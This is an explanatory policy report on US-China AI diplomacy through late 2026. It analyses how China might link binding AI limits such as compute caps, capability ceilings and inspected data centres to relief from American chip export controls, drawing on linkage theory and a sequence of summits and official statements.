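# What China Would Ask For in Return for Binding AI Limits

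## What binding AI limits are and what linkage means

The United States and China develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some researchers and former officials want the two governments to jointly restrict the most dangerous kinds of AI development, much as Washington and Moscow once agreed to restrict nuclear missiles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, and they hold that any such deal must accommodate both countries' strategic interests. China's leaders would be giving up something of military and economic value and would probably want something in return.

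As of December 2026, the United States and China are not negotiating any binding limit on AI. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November and set up a dialogue on AI risks. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. Beijing has therefore never had to say what it would want in return for binding limits, and every claim about its demands is an inference.

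### What counts as a binding limit

A binding AI limit is an obligation between states that caps the development or use of AI and that each side can check. These two features matter more than whether the obligation is a treaty or an executive agreement. The cap can apply to computing power, to what AI systems can do, or to how people use them.

A cap on training compute is the most detailed example. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. They would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and leave smaller ones alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and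 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 5 × 10^24. Both models were already on the market when the draft appeared, so the cap would amount to a halt, preventing developers from repeating training runs they had already completed.

The two states could instead set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. They would agree on a set of tests, such as whether a system can carry out AI research unaided or help someone build a biological weapon, and neither would let its developers exceed an agreed score. Once both governments were satisfied that systems at that level were safe, they would raise the ceiling by the same amount. A capability ceiling addresses the danger more directly than a compute cap does. Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms and data make a model trained with a fixed number of operations more capable over time, so a compute cap becomes less restrictive unless states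 keep lowering it. But a capability ceiling is hard to verify, because test scores depend on how hard the testers try to draw an ability out, and nobody can test a system that its owner keeps hidden.

The third example is inspected data centres, which would limit how AI chips are used. A data centre is a building that houses these chips, often many thousands of them. Each state would declare its large data centres, admit the other's inspectors or monitoring devices, and accept rules on what the chips inside may do. The rules might allow inference, which means running existing models, but forbid training new ones. Without such rules, inspection would help each side see what the other was doing but wouldn't limit it.

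These designs would affect the two countries differently. A cap set below the level of both countries' best models would erase much of the American lead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A freeze on the number of chips each country holds would instead preserve the American advantage, since American companies have more chips. The limit itself could therefore give China part of what it wants, and Chinese negotiators who won a cap that narrowed the gap would have less reason to ask for compensation elsewhere.

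A joint statement differs from a binding limit, under which each side holds back because the other does, and each wants proof of the other's restraint. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, point out that neither leader made this restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it wise for his own reasons, and their officials negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

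The AI texts of 2026 are joint statements by this measure. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reproduces wording from both governments' September announcements that they would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi's November understanding in Shenzhen comes nearer to a limit, because it concerns use. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it as a shared position that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent mentioned no way of checking it, and it is hard to think of one that would not put foreign observers inside a command post.

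### Why chips are the handle

To check a limit on another state's territory, a state needs something physical to count. Chips suit this better than algorithms, which a person can copy in seconds and carry across a border on a memory stick. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and because frontier development takes thousands of them. A few firms make these chips, so states could track new ones from the factory onwards. To find those already in use, governments could combine sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence, inspections at short notice and tips from whistleblowers. US export controls also target chips. They require a licence, often refused, to sell advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and related technology to China. Bessent said in November that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American firm Nvidia,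 was the best that Chinese buyers could get under licence. These controls restrict Chinese compute without China's consent, and they do not restrict American developers. Chips would be an awkward concession for Washington to offer in return for a limit, because it would be supplying China with the same thing the limit has to count.

### Linkage and its forms

Linkage means making agreement on one issue depend on movement on another. In *The Politics of Linkage*, an early attempt to model linkage with simple games, Stein (1980) described it as a state making its actions on one issue depend on what another state does in a different area. An isolated deal, one without linkage, would cover only AI, with no concessions on trade, sanctions or territory.

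A government can link issues in several ways, and the differences matter for forecasting what China would ask. It can set a precondition for talks. It can ask for a side payment, which is a concession on another issue that makes it accept a deal it would otherwise refuse. It can threaten harm in one area unless the other side gives way in another. Or it can argue that two issues are so closely related in substance that they cannot sensibly be settled separately.

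The political scientist Ernst Haas gave the last of these its best-known treatment. In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), he separated tactical from substantive linkage, terms he credited to Kenneth Oye. Tactical linkage joins issues to gain leverage. Substantive linkage rests on a shared belief that one issue really bears on the other. Betts (2006), in *Conceptualising Interconnections in Global Governance*, stresses that for Haas this belief need not be objectively true. Issues come to form a package when policymakers accept a particular account of the problem, its causes and its solutions. Haas called such an account consensual knowledge, and traced it through the 1970s negotiations on the law of the sea.

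By this standard, a request for chips has a good claim to be substantive, because engineers in both countries accept that compute drives what AI systems can do. If Chinese negotiators instead tied an AI limit to lower tariffs on farm goods, which Washington and Beijing are also discussing, they would be using tactical linkage, and both sides would know it.

Betts thinks tactical links work less well, since a side payment is credible only when the parties already see some relation between the issues. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) disagrees and offers a good counterexample. Between 1969 and 1972 the Nixon administration got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying them to an unrelated issue, the return of Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Yet Nixon refused to use security as a lever on Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea,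 whose exports threatened the same American industry and over whom he had similar leverage. This suggests that linkage depends on leaders' choices and not just on the issues themselves. Musgrave's theory, however, concerns a strong state that presents weaker allies with something close to an ultimatum, and neither Washington nor Beijing can treat the other that way. The case shows that an unrelated demand can succeed, but not how often one would succeed between rivals of similar weight.

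### What a second issue does to a bargain

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) classifies the effects of adding issues to a negotiation or removing them. Adding an issue may simply let the stronger party extract more. It may also create a zone of possible agreement, the range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal, where none existed, or it may shrink or destroy an existing zone. Sebenius warns that added complexity and the cost of bargaining can make a simple calculation of these effects wrong.

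Linking two issues may produce an agreement where negotiating over one fails. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicised attempts at linkage looked like efforts by countries to extend their power in one area into others. Their own theory describes linkage that benefits both sides. Suppose an agreement would benefit two countries taken together, but nearly all the gain would go to one of them. The other has no reason to sign, and compensating it with money is usually politically impossible. A second agreement that mostly benefits the other country can balance the first, so that both gain from the pair. The theory fits an AI limit if the limit makes both countries safer while holding China in second place. It is less relevant if Chinese leaders believe that the limit is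 a good bargain on its own.

Musgrave applies the same idea in a model that includes a legislature. Two issues are stuck, one because Congress would veto any change and the other because the foreign government would. A president who combines them can offer both Congress and the foreign government a gain on one issue that outweighs the loss on the other. The package only works if Congress values what it receives more than what it gives up, which is far from certain in this case. MacCarthy and Schonander noted in July that members of Congress were trying to write tougher chip controls into law. A deal that included concessions on chips to win Beijing's agreement might lose support in Congress.

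The two Brookings commentators want export controls kept out of the AI dialogue altogether, and they reject any exchange in which Washington allows exports of more powerful chips in return for Chinese restraint. This is sensible advice for the current dialogue, in which officials compare testing methods, because neither side is giving anything up and so neither needs compensation. In negotiations over a binding limit, however, it would rule out the most obvious thing Washington could offer China.

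### An invented case

Suppose two countries, Arvia and Beldon, fish the same sea. Arvia proposes a cap on each country's catch, with inspectors in the harbours. For years Arvia has refused to sell Beldon its best sonar, which can find both fish and submarines. Beldon wants the sonar and can bring it up in four ways.

| Form of linkage | Position of Beldon's government | If Arvia refuses |
|---|---|---|
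| Precondition | It will discuss a cap only after Arvia has sold it sonar | No talks take place |
| Side payment | It will accept the cap if Arvia sells it sonar | There is no cap, and everything else stays as it was |
| Threat | It will close its ports to Arvia's ships unless Arvia sells it sonar | Arvia ends up worse off than before it raised the matter |
| Bundling in substance | It needs sonar to count the fish, and nobody can set a cap without a count | There may be a cap on paper, but it will not work |

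The forms are less distinct than they look in the table. Whether the sale of sonar is a side payment or belongs with the cap depends on why Arvia banned it. If the ban was meant to protect the fish, a cap with inspectors also protects them, and Arvia loses little by lifting the ban. If Arvia's navy wanted the ban because of the submarines, the cap doesn't address that concern, and allowing the sale is a real sacrifice. American chip controls are hard to classify for the same reason. Bessent told CNBC that US laboratories must keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A limit that inspectors could verify might address the worry about dangerous models, but it would not satisfy someone who wants the lead for its own sake.

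The age of the ban matters too. Suppose Arvia had imposed it a month before the talks. Beldon's ministers would treat an offer to lift it as the withdrawal of a threat and see no reason to give anything in return. After ten years, the people of Arvia would regard the ban as normal and its removal as a gift. Leebron (2002) makes this point in *Linkages*, an article on trade law, where he argues that whether a linkage is exchange or extortion, in Oye's terms, depends on the status quo and the parties' preferences. American officials would see relief from chip controls as a concession. Chinese officials describe the controls as containment, their word for US policy meant to hold back China's development, and on that view relief only repairs an injury. Washington could therefore believe it had made its full concession while Beijing believed it had made none.

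An outsider who hears only a government's announcement cannot tell a precondition from an opening bid. Beldon's government may announce that it will never discuss fish without sonar, and then come to the talks anyway. Arvia can find out which it is by refusing the demand and waiting to see whether Beldon comes.

### Three kinds of evidence

Since Beijing has not had to state terms for a binding limit, its likely terms have to come from evidence of other sorts.

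Statements are the public requests Chinese officials have made in speeches, official readouts and position papers. They are the most direct evidence, but also the easiest to produce. Governments ask for more than they expect to get, and Chinese officials made most of these requests in disputes over trade and technology, without offering AI limits in return.

Precedents are earlier bargains in which the United States wanted an agreement and Moscow or Beijing wanted something else. They are useful because both sides had something to lose, so the record shows what each finally accepted as well as what it demanded. But the Soviet Union was bargaining over missiles that satellites could count, and China had much less to trade in the 1970s than it has now.

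Current talks are the closest evidence in subject and time. The AI discussions of September 2026 took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, as China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. This timing makes linkage easy to arrange, though it does not prove that anyone has tried it. The agenda is modest. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists the sharing of testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Neither requires China to give up much, and a government's behaviour when little is at stake is a weak guide to what it would want for accepting a cap. A demand that appears in all three kinds of evidence deserves more weight than one that appears only in speeches.

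## What Chinese officials have asked for in AI talks

Since 2023 Chinese leaders have published two documents on how the world should govern AI, and they have discussed the subject with American officials at half a dozen meetings. Their positions carry very different weight in a negotiation. Some are red lines, issues on which Beijing says it will not be challenged. Some are standing demands, which Chinese officials repeat to every audience but keep talking even when they are not met. Others are negotiable requests, specific things that Washington could grant and that Beijing has raised as part of a bargain. Washington could grant a negotiable request in return for an AI limit, whereas challenging a red line would wreck the talks.

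### The initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on AI chips the day before. The initiative, a statement of principles, called for every country, whatever its size or political system, to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also called on governments to discuss an international AI body within the United Nations, test systems according to their level of risk, and always keep AI under human control.

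In the same text, China opposed blocs that keep other countries from developing AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt the AI supply chain. The text does not mention the United States, but no other country was restricting AI chip sales on a comparable scale.

Beijing presented its safety principles as things it already believed, and did not make them conditional on the removal of those barriers. Because it has publicly endorsed human control over AI, it can hardly ask Washington for concessions in return for repeating that position. It could still ask for concessions in return for accepting what the initiative leaves out, which is a cap on its own developers and foreign inspectors to check it.

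### Geneva, May 2024

A month after the initiative, Biden and Xi met at Woodside in California and agreed to open government talks on AI. Xi also told Biden there that suppressing Chinese technology deprived the Chinese people of their right to development. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

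Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that Washington sent technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This is supported by China's public account of the day, in which its delegates protested against American restrictions on Chinese AI and repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing the technology. American officials had told reporters beforehand that US technology protection policies were not open to negotiation.

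Singer adds that a "chips for safety" exchange, in which Washington eases chip controls and Beijing accepts stronger AI safety commitments, was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again in 2026. Singer does not say who proposed it. Complaining about the controls is not the same as offering something for their removal, and China's public account of Geneva mentions no such offer.

Relief on chips was not a precondition for the Geneva talks. Washington had ruled it out in advance, and the Chinese delegation came anyway. It is harder to say whether China required it for a second round, which the two governments never held while Biden was president. Disappointment over chips is one possible reason, but the American election also took up much of that autumn.

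### Four red lines and one sentence at Lima

At Biden and Xi's last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Xi listed four red lines for the United States: the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. Only the right to development bears directly on AI, because Xi had already applied the phrase to technology at Woodside. In April 2024 he had told Biden by phone that China would not sit back and watch if the United States insisted on containing China's high-tech development.

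Read literally, this means chip controls cross a red line, but Beijing has not acted as if they do. Washington tightened the controls again two weeks after Lima. China retaliated the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States, but it did not break off relations or refuse to meet. Xi has since met Trump three times in one year with the controls still in force. In practice, the red line on chip controls works as a standing demand. Taiwan is a different case, and Xi names it separately.

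At the same meeting in Lima, the presidents affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. China had suspended arms control talks with Washington four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so it could clearly use security talks as leverage when it wanted to. As far as public accounts show, it asked for nothing in return for the Lima statement. The statement required little of China, since nobody had proposed verifying it and China had shown no wish to let a machine decide on a launch.

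### The Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published its own AI plan, which called for stricter enforcement of export controls. Beijing's 13-point plan concentrates on poorer countries. China offered to help them with computing infrastructure, training and shared standards, and it backed the UN's new scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation. He told the conference that a shortage of AI chips and limits on the exchange of talent were holding the field back.

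The Action Plan repeats China's standing demands to an audience that mostly has no chips to sell or withhold. Its clearest new aim is for China to have a leading place in whatever body governs AI, preferably one with many members rather than two.

This could become awkward in a negotiation over binding limits, because only the United States and China could make such limits effective. Beijing might ask for the UN to endorse the agreement, or for other states to be able to join it. Neither request would require Washington to make concessions on chips or territory, but granting either would be somewhat difficult politically. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

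Chinese officials made their specific requests in that summer's trade talks, where they asked Washington to allow exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Washington could grant this request, and China had something to offer in return.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump's state visit to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 put AI back on the two leaders' agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 19 May that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not mention export controls.

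Beijing had more reason to talk than it had in 2024. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains why in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford University. In the weeks before the summit, the American company Anthropic gave a small group access to Mythos, a model that can find serious weaknesses in software. Chinese officials first dismissed its abilities as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later they worried that American firms would build such tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this gives Beijing an incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. Lee also expects Beijing to deploy AI agents faster, because it sees them as a chance to overtake the United States.

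Singer points to a change among Chinese researchers. Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the results similar to his company's.

If Lee is right, Beijing wants AI talks to provide warning of attacks and some protection against them, a goal unrelated to lifting chip controls. Paul Triolo, an American analyst in the same forum, suggests that Washington consider bringing China under a protective umbrella for defensive uses of such models. Chinese officials have not publicly adopted his proposal, but both sides could see such a concession as part of an AI agreement.

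Most of what Beijing wanted from the summit was not about AI. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, judged that Beijing hoped to extend the trade truce, buy time, and prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Triolo described a narrower aim, a renewed pledge that neither side would take steps the other saw as a major escalation, and thought the summit had failed to produce one. At the formal talks, Xi praised the latest trade round for its "generally balanced and positive outcomes", according to China Daily's *Chinese, U.S. presidents agree on new vision for bilateral ties* (2026).

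The leaders also agreed on a slogan. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the Chinese version listed respect, fairness and reciprocity, but the title of the White House's fact sheet still included only the last two. In Chinese diplomatic usage, "respect" normally covers what Beijing calls its core interests, above all Taiwan, so the extra word is a small example of Beijing pursuing a demand through wording.

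### New York and Washington, September 2026

The American side seems to have done most of the asking on AI in September. Bessent said on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing risks that the two countries share (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, Axios, 2026). Officials met in New York on 20 September and discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to the AFP report *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (eNCA, 2026).

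The Chinese commerce ministry placed its AI dialogue with the US "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The round also covered tariff cuts, a trade council, an investment council and an extension of the truce. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which carries the fuller Chinese statement from the same briefing, reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead their countries' trade teams, also head the AI dialogue.

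The commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue, although officials had met in Geneva two years before. That is correct if it means the first under the trade mechanism, and it also distances the new talks from the Geneva meeting, which went badly. The change of lead negotiator is more revealing. A diplomat led for China in Geneva, but the official who led in New York also negotiates with Washington over tariffs and minerals, so he can quickly judge what China might get in return for a concession on AI.

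Beijing may not have chosen this arrangement alone. Before the May summit, Fudan University's centre for global AI governance noted a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side. If Washington gives the subject to its treasury secretary, He Lifeng is his natural counterpart. The use of the trade channel is stronger evidence that Beijing finds it convenient to link AI to trade than that it insisted on doing so.

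Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. Item 5 covers tariffs, the Board of Trade and the extension of earlier trade outcomes. Item 7 covers the AI Dialogue, the incident channel and the next exchange, planned for November. The AI and trade results came from the same consultations but are listed separately, and the wording does not make either depend on the other.

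| Point | Chinese text | White House text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
| Channel | For AI incidents | For SI incidents |

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials went on writing "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints both governments' versions. The disagreement over a name is trivial in itself, but it shows that each government can announce its own version of a shared text within a day of agreeing to it. That would be a serious fault in a binding limit, because the definition of what is limited decides what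 developers may build.

On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether the bilateral dialogue followed the American model of AI governance and marked a shift in China's position. Guo replied that the UN should be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). China thus kept its demand for a UN-led system while continuing a dialogue outside it. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S* (2026), Guo calls the talks integral to a constructive relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. This mild form of linkage includes no specific demand, but it lets Beijing scale back the AI talks whenever it decides that Washington has stopped being respectful.

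### Shenzhen, November 2026

The third Trump–Xi meeting of the year took place on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had issued a new rule to stop Chinese firms from getting advanced chips through third countries. *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), a Xinhua report, quotes Guo's criticism of the rule on 17 November. Guo said that Washington had stretched the concept of national security too far and was "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. Guo also said that the rule ran "counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides" and promised that China would take necessary steps to protect its interests.

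Two days later Xi met Trump. According to *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xinhua's official English account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He also asked that each side address the other's concerns on trade, and said the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan. The account does not mention chips or the new rule.

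Xi's phrase about human control repeats the wording of the 2023 initiative, so according to the Chinese record he conceded nothing beyond what China had said publicly three years earlier.

The American account also includes the understanding on human involvement in major military operations. Bessent counted this among the major achievements of Trump's Asian trip, according to AsiaOne. The Chinese accounts of the meeting do not mention military decisions. At Lima both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's description. Xi may have agreed to it privately and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have interpreted Xi's general sentence about human control as covering military operations. Until Beijing confirms the military version, it is safer to describe it as something Washington says China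 accepted.

Xinhua's Chinese and English reports of the meeting show how much a readout depends on its editors. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the domestic report, includes Trump's call for closer cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence, which the English version leaves out. It uses the Chinese for "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and the ordinary word for AI when reporting Xi's. It also places Taiwan before trade, drugs and AI, while the English version puts Taiwan last. An analyst who ranked Beijing's priorities by the order of topics would get opposite answers from the two reports, though the same agency published them on the same day.

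### Whether the November exchange took place

The AI Dialogue was due to meet again in November, but there is no public sign that it held a separate session. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the trip, Bessent had described a dialogue in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported. But there is no mention of one in either Xinhua account of 19 November, and by 5 December neither government appears to have published an agenda, a list of participants or a result. Officials may have met quietly alongside the summit, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the dialogue.

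The incident channel is at a similar stage. EconoTimes found that public statements do not specify who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. It also noted that Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

Washington had a fairly specific list of requests for the AI talks, while Beijing did not publish one. The side that asks for more in a negotiation usually has to concede more, and requests on AI safety have come mostly from the United States. Beijing has so far responded with general agreement, which leaves it free to make demands in return once Washington wants a bigger concession than a phone line.

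Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will be more urgent than AI because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, thinks farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls and that both sides may start there to build trust (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

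### Protest and acceptance in the same week

In November, Beijing held its first AI dialogue of the year inside the trade mechanism and called the new chip rule economic coercion. It would have had less reason to do either if it expected to settle AI on its own merits. This suggests that talks on a binding limit would include chips from the start, though the events of November also support the opposite conclusion.

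Yet Xi endorsed AI cooperation three days after the rule appeared. China had postponed arms control talks in 2024, but Xi did not publicly postpone the AI talks or mention the rule in his remarks on AI. This suggests that Beijing doesn't make every AI commitment conditional on chip relief.

China gave up little by making the November commitments, which largely explains why it asked for nothing in return. An alert channel protects China as much as it protects the United States, and refusing it would have hurt Beijing for no gain. The November commitments show that Beijing doesn't ask for concessions when it gives up nothing, but they don't show what it would ask for in return for a cap.

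Timing also mattered, because Xi was hosting a summit that he wanted to present as proof of steady relations, and a quarrel over chips would have spoiled it. Ng notes that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. After putting that much effort into a meeting, a leader may prefer to leave a grievance to his spokesperson and raise it again in a less public setting.

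Guo's wording also suggests that Beijing sees the rule as a trade issue. By saying that the rule broke the two sides' common understandings, Guo treated it as a breach of the trade truce. That truce already involves concessions on minerals and chips. Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, notes in the DigiChina forum that China had suspended its controls on rare earths, the metals that magnets and many electronic parts need, until November 2026, while Washington had eased some controls on chips. Chinese negotiators can therefore seek looser chip controls by offering minerals, without offering any restraint on AI. If minerals are enough, offering chips becomes a less useful way for Washington to obtain an AI limit, because Beijing would expect to get them anyway.

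### Sorting the requests

What China did after a refusal is a better guide to the weight of a demand than the language in which it made it.

| Request | Where Beijing has made it | What Beijing did without it | Best classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| American restraint on Taiwan | Lima, Shenzhen | Suspended arms control talks in 2024 | Red line |
| No challenge to China's political system, or over democracy and human rights | Lima | AI talks have not tested it | Red line |
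| An end to technology containment, as part of the right to development | 2023 initiative, Woodside, Geneva, Lima, November 2026 | Protested, retaliated and kept meeting | Red line in words, standing demand in practice |
| The UN as main channel for AI governance | 2023 initiative, Geneva, 2025 plan, September 2026 | Set up a bilateral dialogue | Standing demand |
| Equal rights to develop AI, with help for poorer countries | 2023 initiative, 2025 plan | Proposed its own organisation | Standing demand |
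| Release of particular products, such as high-bandwidth memory | Trade talks | Carried on bargaining | Negotiable request |
| No new export controls while the truce lasts | Trade talks, November 2026 | Protested, then held the summit | Negotiable request |

Both of China's negotiable requests concern export controls, and Beijing pursued them through the trade talks. Its documents on AI governance, the 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan, contain only principles. In them, China calls for a UN body and fair treatment but does not identify the items for which it has been willing to trade.

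### How far public statements reveal a negotiating position

Chinese officials write for several audiences. They use the 2023 initiative and the 2025 plan to court countries that resent American control of advanced technology. The foreign ministry's protests also reassure Chinese companies and the public that the government is defending them. Beijing can address all these audiences without revealing how much relief it would settle for, and as a negotiator it has good reason to hide that.

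Chinese officials have condemned chip controls for years and publicly demand their removal, but some of them evidently do not want China to buy much of what the controls restrict. When Washington approved Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing held up the purchases, according to Lee and to Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, both writing in the DigiChina forum. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" in November. Chinese AI firms want the computing power, but security officials fear dependence on an American supplier. An American negotiator who offered more H200s in return for a cap might find that Beijing did not much value the offer.

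Official statements show which demands Beijing would be embarrassed to abandon. A demand that has appeared in every text since 2023, such as the UN's leading role, will probably appear in some form in any agreement. The statements also show what Chinese leaders will endorse without getting anything in return, which so far includes human control over AI in general and over nuclear launch decisions in particular. They are nearly useless for judging how much China would want, because no Chinese text specifies how many chips or which machines would be enough, or how long a suspension of controls would have to last.

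Chinese officials have never publicly said that they would accept a limit on AI if Washington lifted its controls, or that they would refuse one if it did not. Singer's account of Geneva comes closest, but it is an American analyst's interpretation of a delegation's motives. The Miami summit may give a better clue. In September, Beijing listed trade as item 5 and AI as item 7, without linking them. A Chinese text that put chip controls and AI safety in the same item would be the first official sign that Beijing meant to exchange AI limits for relief from chip controls.

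## Relief from controls on chips and chipmaking equipment

When Chinese officials discuss technology with Washington, they complain most often about export controls, and they usually sum up the complaint as a demand to end "containment". Negotiators could not put that demand into an agreement, because nobody could say when Washington had complied. But it covers four narrower requests that Washington could grant: finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking equipment, and a promise to add no new controls. Chinese AI companies would gain most from the finished chips, while Chinese chipmakers would gain most from memory and equipment and might lose sales if American chips came in freely.

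### Finished AI chips

The United States does not sell China its best AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set the current limit in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now review licence applications case by case for chips below two performance ceilings, and presume denial for any stronger chip.

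The first ceiling is a total processing performance of 21,000. This measure is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The second ceiling is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which is how fast the chip can read its own memory. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a processing performance of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not qualify because its processing performance is about 36,000.

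To get a licence, an exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Sales of a chip to China may not exceed half of what American customers have bought for use at home. The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared. As American buyers move to newer models, they will stop buying the H200, and the ceiling on Chinese purchases will stop rising. The concession will be worth less every year unless Washington extends it to a newer chip. Nvidia intends the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip, for the Chinese market, but Washington had not agreed to release it by May, according to the news site Domino Theory.

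Further relief would therefore mean Blackwell chips or their successors. Unofficial prices in China give some idea of how much buyers value them. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites a source who saw eight-chip H200 servers offered for more than 6 million yuan in October, about three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan.

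Washington has already allowed sales of finished chips to China without getting a commitment on AI safety in return. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received a 25% fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. Earlier that year, during a dispute over rare earths, Washington had allowed sales of a weaker chip, the H20. Chinese negotiators would have good reason to think that a cap on their country's AI development is a lot to give up for access that Washington recently offered for a fee.

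### High-bandwidth memory

The most specific request on record concerns high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on HBM as part of a trade deal, before a possible summit between Trump and Xi. The officials had told this to experts in Washington, according to a Reuters summary carried by Deccan Herald. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry did not comment. Governments often pass requests through outside experts to test the reaction without committing themselves, so the report is better evidence of what Beijing wanted than of what it would have offered in return.

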